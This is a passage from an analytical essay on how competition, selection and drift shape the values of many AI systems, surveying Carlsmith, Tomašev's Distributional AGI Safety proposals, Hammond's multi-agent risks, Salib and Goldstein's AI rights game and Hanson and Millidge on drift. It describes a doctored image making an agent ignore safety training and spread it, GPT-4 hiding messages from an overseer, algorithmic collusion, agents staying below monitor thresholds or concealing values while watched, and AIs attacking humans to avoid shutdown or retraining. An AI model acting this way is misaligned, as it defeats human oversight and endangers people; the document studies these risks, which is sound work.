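
If systems with good values can compete as well as others and keep those values, competition continues but doesn't affect which values win. Writers on this subject call this "decoupling". It fails if either condition isn't met, as the example of 100 systems shows. The table gives average giving after 100 periods as a share of all output.

| | Values copied perfectly | Givers lose a hundredth of their commitment each period |
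|---|---|---|
| Givers hand over 10% from the start | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Givers wait 100 periods, then start giving | 5% | 1.8% |

Average giving ends up at about the same level with patience but imperfect copying as with perfect copying but no patience. It stays at its original 5% only with both patience and perfect copying. Givers whose commitment shrinks give less away and so grow faster, which is why the top right figure is 0.9%. It would be 0.6% if growth rates were fixed.

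The supports also affect each other, because keeping one's values can be a competitive disadvantage. An agent that loves pleasure can postpone its enjoyment and work as hard as one that loves work, but only if it makes sure that its later selves and successors still want what it wants. It has to test new designs before using them and be careful about making copies. An agent that is happy for any successor to have power can skip these precautions.

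Suppose this checking lowers the patient givers' growth from 20% to 19% per period. After 100 periods, their share of resources has fallen from 50% to about 30%, and average giving is 3%. If they skipped the checks and lost a hundredth of their commitment each period, average giving would be 1.8%, so the checks are worthwhile by the givers' own standards. But the givers still lose ground to systems that don't care how their successors turn out.

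Competition may favour moderately stable values. A lineage that doesn't pass on its values at all leaves no successors like itself, while one that allows only perfect copies is slow to adopt better designs. Human history offers some support. The most powerful societies today are not the ones that try hardest to control what their members believe, and some countries have had great influence through colonies that later broke away from them. However, those societies could not copy a mind exactly or inspect its reasoning. If AI systems can check their successors' values easily enough, the disadvantage of strict copying could become too small to matter.

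The methods in *AGI and Lock-in* don't establish how much a competitor would have to spend to keep its AI's values stable, because Finnveden and colleagues mostly have in mind one dominant institution. Such an institution can use slow and expensive ways of checking its AI, since it can ban the faster, unaligned kind. It can also stop research into any idea that seems likely to change its values. One company among many can't do either without falling behind. The paper also describes conditions under which the world's values might settle without a dominant institution: technology has stopped producing major surprises, humans no longer die of old age, people can cheaply and reliably align AI with any goal, and systems with different goals are equally good at gaining power. The last condition is close to the strategy-stealing assumption, so the paper's case for stability in a multipolar world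 partly depends on the case for competitiveness.

A failure to decouple would hurt bad systems as well as good ones. An AI with the goal of turning the universe into paperclips has to preserve that goal through the same redesigns and spend the same resources checking that it has survived. Continued competition would therefore make it harder for anyone to impose a fixed goal on the future, whether good or bad.

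### When good values are a disadvantage

Carlsmith thinks that goodness may have trouble competing even if people solve the technical alignment problem. He grants that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost any job, but he doesn't think this shows that goodness can't compete. A parent who hires a security guard directs the guard's work without doing it. In the same way, AI could do the work for purposes based on human values.

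An alignment tax is the competitive strength that a system or its developer loses by serving human interests. One part is technical, since it may be harder to train an AI to do good than to win clicks. The other part comes from what good values require, and it would remain even if researchers removed the technical part.

Carlsmith also distinguishes two kinds of harmful competition that people often confuse. In the first, such as an arms race, both sides would prefer to have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else. Alexander's fish farmers are in a similar position. Agreement can solve these problems if the parties can trust or enforce it, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help them do so. In the second, a competitor wants what the others want to avoid, so agreement doesn't help. A farmer who cares only about owning more farms than anyone else has no interest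 in a clean lake for its own sake.

His main example is a system that values only growth, which he calls a "locust". A paperclip maximiser wants resources in order to use them, so it would rather not burn half a galaxy in a race with a rival. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, so no one can offer it a slower race that it would prefer.

Shulman would reply that systems with good values can also use up resources in the race for territory, as long as doing so leaves more for happy lives in the end, and can stop once there is little left to race for. Whether this is enough depends on whether they can defend what they already hold. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, their rivals get only the territory they reach first. If attack takes fewer, systems with good values have to keep arming themselves indefinitely, and they can't negotiate an end to it.

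It is also unclear who would build a locust, since most people want AI that does something for them. Carlsmith concedes that he chose the rival's values from all possible values, and that real competition might never produce such a rival. Growth could still gradually become a goal in itself. A company may first want to expand so that it can serve its customers better, and later judge every decision by how much it expands. Chassang's farms could change in the same way, without anyone deciding that they should value only growth.

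Moral constraints are a more familiar disadvantage, as in Hendrycks's comparison of an AI that obeys the law with one that only avoids getting caught. Honesty can make up for the options it rules out when others can recognise it and have time to act on it. It doesn't help much against a theft that nobody detects, or one so large that the thief no longer needs anyone's trust. Some strategies may also be bad in themselves, such as running a workforce of suffering AI systems, and good systems could copy these only by doing the harm they exist to prevent. Carlsmith notes that the evidence that free societies outperform dictatorships covers only about a century and a small part of the range of possible political systems.

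Systems that protect humans have an additional weakness, since humans are fragile and can't move to another planet at short notice. Feeding and housing them may be cheap in a rich world, but defending them could be expensive. An enemy with no humans to protect could release a virus that harms only living things, or threaten to. Humans would be safer if good systems controlled most resources and could stop anyone from making such weapons. This remedy is plausible, but it requires enforcement against others as well as good values.

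A system that is indifferent to its own drift has the advantage described above, because it can skip the checks on its successors. But its descendants may want something quite different from what it wanted, and some may come to care about people, so although good values lose influence, it is hard to say which values replace them. Systems that act without reflecting have a related advantage. One that never asks whether its strategy causes suffering can act sooner than one that does, even if it would be horrified by the answer.

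Finally, some values may be easier to spread by persuasion. A simple and exciting creed might attract more converts than a complicated and cautious one, regardless of which is better. An AI could protect itself by refusing to listen to certain kinds of arguments, and Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could use simple filters to recognise troublesome arguments and keep them away from its systems. But both methods would block some correct arguments, so the AI would keep its mistakes along with its good values. The filters also wouldn't protect the AI's owners, who could be persuaded themselves and order a different AI.

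These cases don't show that systems with good values will lose. The disadvantage could be small in several of them, or other advantages could outweigh it. Competition may also not produce a single ranking, since a strategy can beat one rival and lose to another. But if even one of the cases is serious, good design in the other systems may not be enough to deal with it.

### What limiting competition would cost

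Where agreement can't help, Carlsmith thinks the standard solution is to prevent the dangerous competitor from arising or from growing too powerful. That could mean banning the creation of systems with locust-like values, or limiting space colonisation, reproduction, technological progress or military power.

He finds these measures frightening. They resemble the myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him. Someone would have to decide which new kinds of mind are too dangerous to exist before those minds had done anything wrong. Whoever made that decision would also need to look far ahead and keep control of their own institutions, because the same selection for power could begin again inside those institutions.

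People who propose such controls usually imagine the version they would like best, but they could get a totalitarian state, or an incompetent one that protects existing interests as guilds and monopolies did. Preventing dangerous competition might also prevent experiments, discoveries and moral progress. And the competitive world might be less bleak than it looks. Locusts would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and nobody knows whether such minds would be conscious or whether anything in their lives would be good.

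Even so, Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of limitation, at least on systems that value only growth. He accepts that this is close to the particular limits liberal democracies already put on markets. This is a significant concession to supporters of global rules, but it is narrower than a case for a world authority over everything AI systems do, because a ban on a few kinds of system could leave the rest free to compete. How intrusive the ban would be depends largely on how easily inspectors could recognise a forbidden system, and systems that value only growth would have good reason to disguise themselves.

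### What developers write into their systems

Developers already try to put good values into each system. They train models on examples and ratings of good behaviour, and some publish documents that describe the character or conduct they want.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, in which it says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules but also sets a few absolute limits. It wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI during the current stage of AI development. Claude should not help other AI systems, including copies of itself, evade that oversight. If the agents around it drift towards something harmful, it should refuse to go along and tell a human where it can. When Claude helps develop other models, Anthropic also asks it not to steer them towards its own views or try to preserve its own traits.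 This limits one way values could pass between systems without anyone's approval.

The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on a chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. Text that reaches the model through a tool or a file, which would often include messages from another company's agent, has no authority by default. OpenAI also tells its models not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating computing power.

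Both companies address concentrated power. Anthropic forbids Claude to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. It reasons that people trying to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could make those others unnecessary, so it wants Claude to refuse as a soldier or an official might. OpenAI says humanity should control how AI is used, and that the company won't let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life.

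These instructions are in tension with the strategy-stealing assumption. A system that avoids gathering power on its own behalf can't carry out the strategy of competing hard now and giving later. It can only help people who choose that strategy, and they have to direct it well. The restriction makes the system safer if its values turn out to be wrong, which is a good reason for it while developers can't reliably verify values. But it also means the present documents don't aim to produce the tireless, benevolent competitors that the view relies on.

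Each document also covers only one company's models. If several companies have systems of similar ability, someone Claude refuses to help with a coup can try another system. Anthropic can train Claude to refuse, but it cannot control what a rival's model does.

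## The view that rules between systems can do the work

Since no developer controls how other companies' models behave, some researchers want to design the setting in which AI systems interact and trade. They think that good values in each system aren't enough, and that a world authority is more than the problem requires. People already use contracts, licences, credit records and insurance to deal with strangers whose values they don't share, and similar arrangements might work for AI systems.

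Rules of this kind can act on both terms of the Price equation. A rule that makes non-givers lose customers lowers their growth factor w, and a rule that companies must retest each new version limits Δz. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 publications, also treats alignment among many agents as a governance issue that depends on how the agents interact and how people organise them.

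### Why the network matters

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear across a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report and divides up the work. Another finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first agent combines the results. Businesses tend towards this arrangement because the best general model is too expensive for most tasks.

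Tests of the individual agents would miss an ability that only the group has. The group could also gain such an ability suddenly if someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks to existing agents. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, think their proposals would also apply if there were many generally intelligent systems, so the proposals don't depend on this forecast.

Networks can also spread errors. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles eight times, in a different style each time, and then answer factual questions about them. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%, a loss of roughly 6% per rewrite. The style changes probably made the loss worse, and the test measured factual accuracy, not values. But it shows that a chain of small changes can add up to a large loss even if nobody intends it.

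Some errors spread because attackers design them to. In one experiment Hammond and colleagues describe, a single doctored image made an AI agent ignore its safety training and pass the image on. The number of steps needed to compromise a whole network of up to a million agents grew only logarithmically with the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, for example, compromising a million takes 20 steps.

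They also discuss selection, which they define to include the choices developers, customers and regulators make about which models to keep. If developers choose systems by relative performance, a system can gain when others do worse, which could favour aggression or spite. Rewarding absolute performance might avoid this, though they list the size of the effect as an open question.

But rules probably can't do everything. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, populations of three 2024 models played the same cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. The rules were identical, so the differences came from the models, and rules that work well for one population may not work for another.

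### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: the design of the market, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They don't expect any single measure to be enough.

The market layer does the most to counter selection against careful agents. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose customers to careless ones, as the givers lose ground to the non-givers in the example of 100 systems. Under the proposal, careful agents would receive a certificate that lets them charge more. If the higher price added two percentage points to the givers' growth, selection against them would stop. Agents would also be charged for harm to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with material 95% the same as what was already there would pay a high fee, because it makes the database worse for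 everyone else. The proposal acknowledges that such costs are often hard to estimate in advance.

They also want to limit how agents spread. If an agent creates new agents too quickly or takes too much computing power, the market could quarantine it or cap its resources. This limits w without anyone needing to know the agent's values, which is useful if those values are hard to inspect. But it holds back good systems along with bad ones, so it does more to give people time to respond than to change the mix.

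Identity and reputation help with transmission. Each agent, and any agent it creates, would have a cryptographic identifier linking it to a verified legal owner. A lineage would then keep its record even if it produced a successor with a new name. Before taking on important work, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

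The agent standards set conditions of entry that depend on how each system's own values are designed. Each agent must resist attacks, stop when an authorised person tells it to, and pass alignment tests. Periodic retesting would limit how far its values could drift between tests.

Monitoring could catch what those tests miss, such as a fall in average giving when no single system has changed. Tomašev and colleagues mostly want monitors to look for collusion, concentrated resources and sudden jumps in ability. To detect value drift, monitors would also need to estimate the systems' values and weight them by each system's size. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the warning thresholds secret, since agents could otherwise stay just below them.

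The outside layer includes liability, insurance and limits on concentrated power. Courts might hold a group of agents responsible as a unit, much as they hold a company responsible for what its employees do together. Insurers could charge more for risky agents, or refuse to cover them and so keep them out of any market that requires insurance.

Several layers help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If each of four layers independently misses a tenth of dangerous changes, one dangerous change in 10,000 gets past all of them. If all four miss the same tenth, one in ten does. Shared failures are a serious concern because the AI judges and monitors may run on the same few models as the agents they check.

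The agents may also work together against the rules. Hammond and colleagues cite a study which found that, after many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations. This suggests that the algorithms had learned to avoid competing. In an experiment, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26% of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing. So even a complete record of what agents write to each other may not reveal what they communicate.

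Most of the framework remains untested, and the authors present many of its parts as open research problems.

### Whose interests the rules serve

A market can run smoothly and still harm people outside it. In Critch's production web, the companies may honour every contract while using up the farmland and drinking water that everyone else needs.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives an account of alignment that allows for this view. It borrows the idea of a principal, someone who delegates a task to an agent, from economics. On this account, alignment depends on whether the system's objective matches what the principal wants, whether the principal has enough information to check, and whose interests count when principals disagree. Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others.

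Predictive policing can fail on all three. Its stated purpose is to reduce crime, but the software predicts where crime will occur. It learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where police already patrol. More patrols produce more arrests, which then seem to justify more patrols. Residents of the patrolled areas can't inspect the system and have little say in how the police use it.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance, because any solution that assumes a fixed objective or a fixed group of principals will eventually fail as systems drift from the conditions they were designed for. Institutions therefore have to keep correcting such solutions. Regulators and review boards can decide which objectives to permit, auditors can reduce the gap in information, and public consultation can give affected people a say.

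This supports rules outside the system, but it doesn't show that they must be global. A company or a country could run most of these institutions. If a conflict of interests is local, a global body might understand it less well.

Part of the argument also creates a difficulty for certificates. LaCroix thinks nobody can measure, even in principle, how misaligned a system is when its objective is complex, because anyone who could measure this could have used that knowledge to write a better objective. That seems too strong, since people can often recognise a bad result without being able to say in advance what a good one would be. But a market that pays extra for a high test score will attract systems that are good at the test. Rules about observable conduct, such as whether an agent pays its debts and stops when told to, avoid much of this difficulty.

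### Giving AI systems a stake in peace

The bonds in Tomašev's market belong in practice to human owners. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AI systems themselves own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. They think these rights would make humans safer, even from systems whose goals differ from ours. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

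They model humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. The numbers show how much each side gains:

| | AIs leave humans alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AIs alone | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 when each could have had 3,000. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

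A right not to be shut down is also unreliable. Humans could still make the AIs work for them, and the AIs would accept this only if they got more than 1,000. Humans would have to keep more than 3,000, because otherwise they would do better to leave the AIs alone, which would tempt the AIs to attack. Both conditions can be met when a one-sided attack yields 5,000, but not when it yields 3,999. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would respect the right, since humans would gain by violating it.

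Contracts are different because both sides gain from trade. A buyer and a seller who can't go to court each do better by cheating, so they may never trade. If the victim can sue, each does better by keeping the deal. Courts couldn't enforce a promise by humans and AIs not to destroy each other, since the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. But they could enforce many small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a new medicine, and the prospect of more deals makes peace more valuable.

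Suppose trade adds 100 a year to each side's 3,000. Peace then matches the value of a successful surprise attack after 20 years and exceeds it after that. However, a side that expects to stop needing the other within 20 years would still gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think humans could have something to sell for a long time, even if AIs become better at every task, because the AIs' time would be worth more on other work. But they accept that some future systems may be powerful enough to need nothing from humans.

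The proposal is meant to keep peace between parties with different values, so it could limit the damage from value drift without stopping the drift. It could also strengthen selection, because an AI that owns its earnings can reinvest them for its own purposes, and one that cares only about growth will reinvest everything. But an AI with property has something a court can take away, which is why Salib and Goldstein see these rights as necessary before the law can impose duties on AI systems.

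The model also treats all AIs as a single player. The paper defends this partly on the grounds that the first system with general intelligence may have no rivals. In a world with many AIs of similar ability, one AI could keep most of what it gains from an attack while every other AI loses its trade with humans. The others would have a reason to stop it, but the model can't show whether they would.

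### Places without rules

All these proposals need someone who can revoke an identifier, seize a bond or hear a lawsuit. Anyone who moves elsewhere may also escape them. Suppose that, in the example of 100 systems, all the givers are in a country that requires giving and all the non-givers are abroad. Average giving still falls as much as it did without the law, and it falls further if some domestic systems leave.

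Tomašev and colleagues therefore want international agreements that leave no safe havens for misaligned agents. They also warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture any central infrastructure that enforces the rules. So although this view is based on rejecting a world authority, it seems to require one, with the same dangers.

One possible solution is a club like the one the economist William Nordhaus proposed for climate policy, where each country is tempted to let the others pay for cutting emissions. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from countries that stayed out. An outsider would then have a selfish reason to join if the tariff cost it more than the carbon price would. Members could impose the tariff at their own borders without having authority over outsiders.

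An AI club could let only systems that comply sell to its customers. Suppose a system's growth is proportional to the share of the world market it can sell to. Givers can sell everywhere and grow 18% per period. Non-givers would grow 20% with full access, but they can't sell to the club's share of the market.

| Club's share of the world market | Non-givers' growth | Average giving after 100 periods |
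|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 19% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 18% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 10.0% |

Giving reduces growth by only a tenth, so a club with a tenth of the market is enough to stop selection against it. If giving halved growth, the club would need half the market. The more a rule reduces growth, the larger the club must be, and a rule that reduces it severely needs nearly universal agreement.

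This assumes that a company must comply everywhere to sell to the club. If it can sell one version inside the club and another outside, it will do even better. If the club has half the market, a company that gives 10% on its club sales and nothing elsewhere grows 19%, faster than companies that give on all their sales. Average giving then moves towards 5%, or towards 1% if the club has a tenth of the market. Nordhaus's tariff applies to all of an outsider's exports, so a country can't escape it by making only its exports clean. An AI club would also have to judge how a company behaves everywhere, which is harder than checking its products at the border.

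### An agent from outside the club

Suppose a company in a country without rules wants its purchasing agent to buy supplies for hospitals in a club country. Under rules like Tomašev's, the company would first have to register the agent and prove who owns it. The agent would then take the club's tests, and the company would buy insurance and deposit a bond. The club would give the agent access to order systems but not to patient records, and keep a log of its transactions.

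Suppose a supplier offers the agent $10,000 to steer an order its way. If overseers catch one such deal in 20, the bond must be more than $200,000 to make the deal a loss on average. If they catch half, it must be more than $20,000. A company that is caught also loses future business, so an established company may need a smaller bond than one that plans to leave after a single deal. Large bonds would also keep out honest small companies, which gives the club a reason to spend money on better detection. For this kind of misconduct, the method could work well even though the company's own government does nothing.

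It works less well when the agent changes. The company may retrain it at home and connect the new version under the old identifier. A cryptographic key wouldn't reveal the change, because it only proves who holds the key. The club could require the model to run on computers that its inspectors control and retest it after every update. But an agent that learns from its work also changes between updates, through its memory and the text it reads. Retesting it every day might cost more than the hospitals save by using it.

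The agent may also hire unregistered agents back home. The club can require registration for agents that its members' agents create, but it may see only a finished recommendation, with no way to tell who produced it. Human reviewers could question some of these recommendations, but Tomašev and colleagues worry that capable systems could produce more than people can check, or manipulate the reviewers.

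If the agent hides its values and behaves well while the hospitals are watching, no bond is large enough to deter it, because the chance of catching it is close to zero until it acts on those values. The club still gets honest purchasing until then, but the club also helps the agent's owner grow, and the owner can spend the profits on systems that never enter the club.

Exclusion has no effect on systems that don't need the club's customers. A military system gets its funding from a government, a system that steals computing power doesn't need permission to sell, and the firms in a mature production web could trade only with one another. To influence such systems, a club would have to control something else they need, such as advanced chips, or its members would have to reach an agreement with the governments that host them.

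## The view that values should be left to change

People who favour a world authority, good design or rules between systems all want to stop values from drifting. Some writers doubt that this is a sensible goal. Some think drift is a normal part of history and see no reason to hold AI systems to a stricter standard than our own grandchildren. Others expect competition to produce values worth having, or think fixing values in place would be worse than letting them change.

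None of these arguments requires people to welcome every change, so it matters which changes they cover.

### Changes that people would endorse

A change in values counts as endorsed if the people who held the old values would accept it after careful thought, with good information and without manipulation. A man in 1750 who saw nothing wrong with slavery might have changed his mind if he had listened to slaves and examined his own reasons. He probably wouldn't have accepted a change caused by an addictive drug.

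The Price equation doesn't distinguish changes in values that people would welcome from changes they would object to. Suppose an AI system cuts its giving from 10% of its output to 5%. It may have found a way to do people as much good with half the resources, which they would welcome, or it may have noticed that generous systems grow slowly, in which case they would object to the cut. Δz, the change in the share it gives, is −5 percentage points in both cases.

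The test is hard to apply because people's conclusions depend on whom they talk to, and a persuasive AI system might convince them of almost anything. People who start with different values may also endorse different changes. But the test does rule some things out, since nearly everyone would reject a future in which nothing matters except growth.

### Whether drift is normal

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that people who fear AI are mostly afraid of change in values, which is much older than AI. He thinks the history of values looks like a random walk, a path on which each step goes in an unpredictable direction. A random walk has no natural limit. If the steps are independent and similar in size, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after a hundred times as many changes, values will typically be about ten times as far from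 where they began.

Hanson lists seven things that affect how values change:

- Inertia: values change less when entrenched systems depend on them.
- Growth: civilisation as a whole gains influence over more of the world.
- Competition: values that keep winning contests become more common.
- Influence drift: power moves between actors at random.
- Internal drift: an individual's values change over time.
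- Culture drift: people's values change together.
- Context: technology, wealth and other conditions alter the rest.

Competition and influence drift change who has resources, so they belong to the selection term of the Price equation. That term includes luck because it measures only whether growth and values are correlated. Internal drift and culture drift belong to the transmission term.

Hanson expects AI to speed these processes up but not to change the problem much. AI systems will take over roles that people once held, which should push them towards fairly human values, at least while people supervise them closely. Designers might also protect a system's values by storing them redundantly in a small, separate part of it. This would reduce internal and cultural drift, but some systems would still gain influence at the expense of others.

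Hanson grants that the outlook is dire for anyone who cares about the distant future and strongly dislikes values far from their own. Such a person might reasonably want a world government. He thinks this would be too hard and too dangerous for now, and treats drift as a possibly regrettable fact of life. So his argument is mainly that people can't stop drift, not that they should welcome it.

He is more welcoming in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He defines "genes" as whatever parts of us shape our behaviour and that of our descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least 10,000 years. He argues that AI systems are our descendants too, because we are now passing friendship, laughter, law and liberty on to them. He adds that natural selection favours caring about one's descendants, even very different ones.

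But the fact that natural selection favours something doesn't mean people should want it. AI systems are also our descendants on this definition only to the extent that they keep what they inherit, and how much they will keep is in doubt.

Hanson also accuses his opponents of a double standard. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill everyone or seize their property, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims, so he concludes that the extra fear is just partiality towards one's own group. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he asks readers how sure they are that human descendants would be much less likely to kill earlier generations if culture changed far faster than it does now.

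One reader replied that he generally welcomes new technology, and that his fear comes from what humans have done to less intelligent species. Biology is also a reason to treat changes in human and AI values differently. Human values have varied enormously, but every generation has had roughly the same bodies and brains, so some values, such as attachment to one's children, are found nearly everywhere. If biology keeps human values within some range, their history is less like a random walk than Hanson suggests. AI systems don't have this biological limit, though training on human writing may partly replace it.

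*Tales from the Drift Wars*, by Lantz, paraphrases a conversation between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. Grace said it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she thinks good. Hanson asked whether she was worried about the speed of change or expected AI to bring a different kind of change. She could consistently object to both, and to unendorsed drift among humans. Readers commenting on Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* noted that earlier humans don't endorse value drift either. They also mocked the idea that, since we can't guarantee that future humans will keep our values, we should be fairly relaxed about AIs murdering us in the next decade.

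The consistency argument is a good one, but it mostly makes the problem larger, because if unendorsed drift is bad, it is bad whoever's values are drifting. Such drift has happened throughout history, which shows that it is hard to prevent, and there is no reason to expect that people would endorse where a random walk leads.

### Hanson's later worry about culture

In recent years Hanson has become much more worried about drift, at least in human culture. Peasants once lived in hundreds of thousands of separate cultures, and famine, disease and war weeded out the ones that worked badly. Now there are far fewer cultures, they change quickly, and they rarely die out. He thinks cultures are therefore drifting into habits that will eventually ruin them. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as feeling "betrayed and adrift" and no longer able to stay loyal to his culture.

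In *The End of Culture*, Hanson proposes to replace accidental change with "deliberate steering" rather than leave values alone. People would have to learn how to manage cultures, perhaps starting with companies. They would also need more competent governments, and one of his suggestions is futarchy, a system in which voters choose goals and betting markets choose policies. Hardest of all, they would have to care more about whether their culture can survive.

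In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson says he thinks capitalism could select among AI cultures strongly enough to end cultural drift. People resist letting markets run more of human life, but they seem to mind less when markets run AI. The plan would fail if people loved AI systems so much that they shielded them from the market, or feared them so much that they passed laws tying them to human culture.

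Hanson uses "cultural drift" to mean change that selection doesn't correct. Value drift in the broader sense includes the effects of selection, so his remedy could end cultural drift but increase value drift. The cultures that made the most money might be very different from the ones AI systems started with. A reader objected that the obvious way for an AI culture to adapt would be to cut humans out of the loop. Another pointed out that "adaptive" can mean making a profit, spreading a culture or having more children, and that these don't always go together, since rich capitalist countries have low birth rates.

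### Whether competition can produce good values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a more hopeful case for competition in a talk at a San Diego workshop in December 2025. Alexander feared that competition would strip away everything except the drive to compete. Millidge questions this with an example from nature. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others.

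One reason is that an organism has limited energy, so being better at one thing means being worse at another. Another is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. When one species spreads, others gain by specialising against it, and species with unrelated strategies do relatively better.

This could make a large difference to the 100 AI systems. Suppose non-givers grow 25% per period when they are very rare, and their growth rate falls by one percentage point for every ten-point rise in their share of resources. At half of all resources they grow 20%, as in the original example. Givers always grow 18%, so non-givers stop gaining share once they hold 70%. Average giving slowly settles at 3% of output instead of continuing to fall towards zero.

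However, this depends on whether the success of non-givers creates an opening for givers in particular. Frequency-dependent selection preserves variety, but a varied population of AI systems could still contain none that cares about humans.

Millidge thinks competition produced human kindness, because people who cooperate can beat people who fight alone. Friendship helps a group hold together, while anger and envy lead its members to punish cheats and bullies. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas such as duty and justice. Liberalism spread partly because it let people with different beliefs work together, and liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries. Millidge doubts that these values needed a break from competition to develop. He thinks that when the pressure eases, creatures mostly drift towards things that are neither useful nor good.

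If he is right, competing AI systems might develop values people would recognise. But he says this happens only under certain conditions, and he isn't sure that AI systems will meet them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI systems might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The rest can band together against a bully | One system may become stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from trade | Each side has a reason to deal | A system that wants only paperclips has little to trade with one that wants only staplers |
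| Cheating is possible but others can punish it | Many human values exist to prevent cheating | Systems that can read each other's thoughts may not need those values |
| Repeated dealings and memory | Cheats lose later deals | Longer memories could make cooperation stronger |
| Good communication | Large groups can coordinate | Systems could exchange thoughts directly |
| Limited computation | Simple rules such as "don't steal" save working out each case | Systems may be able to calculate exactly when stealing pays |

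AI systems might also merge, so that there are no longer separate agents with reasons to be kind to one another.

The need for repeated dealings comes from game theory. Suppose two agents each gain 3 from an honest deal. If one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing, and if both cheat they get 1 each. An agent that cheats once loses its partner's trust for good, so it gets 5 the first time and 1 each time after that. If there is always a 90% chance of another deal, an agent gains 30 on average by staying honest and only 14 by cheating. Honesty does at least as well as cheating whenever that chance is at least 50%.

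The agents in this calculation don't need to like each other, and much of the discussion under the talk was about that. One commenter distinguished caring about friendship for its own sake from being friendly because it helps with something else. People quickly drop useful habits once they stop being useful. The commenter learned as a child to ask his parents for lifts, and he stopped almost as soon as he no longer needed lifts. In the example, an agent should start cheating once the chance of another deal falls below 50%, however long it has been honest. An AI system that expects to stop needing humans may be in that position.

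Another commenter accepted that AI systems might develop trust, reputation and even a kind of affection among themselves, but saw no good reason to expect these relationships to include humans or conscious AI systems. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, which is useful, but a world containing only companies would be dead. A third noted that human goodness developed among people of similar power, and that how humans have treated other animals is not encouraging.

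In reply, Millidge mostly agreed that no natural force reliably produces goodness. He claimed only that competition can produce it, and did so in humans. He wrote that cooperation may be a common outcome, but that it doesn't have to involve humans or lead to values we would consider good.

Even the human case is weaker evidence than it looks. Competition shaped the standards by which people judge their own values, so we should expect them to approve of those values. Creatures with quite different values might approve of theirs just as much.

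Millidge also sees how cooperation could undo the conditions it depends on. Empires stop growing partly because a general may turn on the ruler who sent him, but an AI system could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Groups of systems might then join into larger and larger minds, until one of them dominates. Millidge hopes that such a mind would need values broad enough to attract new members. But a commenter pointed out that a system with 1% of the bargaining power could gain by joining even if its goal got only 1% of the weight. Humans who joined with little power might get a similarly small say.

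So the talk doesn't show that people would endorse what competition produces. They might if humans remain useful partners for a long time, or if systems come to value friendship for its own sake. Millidge is relying on good initial values as well as competition. He wants developers to align as many systems as possible, so that aligned systems can band together against the rest, and he wants humans to join AI society through direct links to their brains.

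### Whether anyone could fix values in place

Another worry is that preventing drift would do more harm than drift itself, because making today's values permanent would also keep today's mistakes. Making the values of 1750 permanent, for example, might have preserved slavery. This argument is strongest under the test of endorsement, because stopping all drift also stops the changes that people would accept on reflection.

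Wolf Tivy doubts that anyone could do this for long. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) gives three reasons why no singleton could keep its values. First, the concepts behind any set of values go out of date as the world changes, and Tivy thinks this has happened to the 18th-century idea of liberty. Second, a singleton would have to divide its work among specialised parts, and without an outside enemy these would start to compete for power. Third, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years trying and failing to design an AI that could prove it would keep its goals as it improved itself. Tivy suspects the reason is fundamental. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, and an agent that tries to prove its own reasoning reliable runs into similar trouble.

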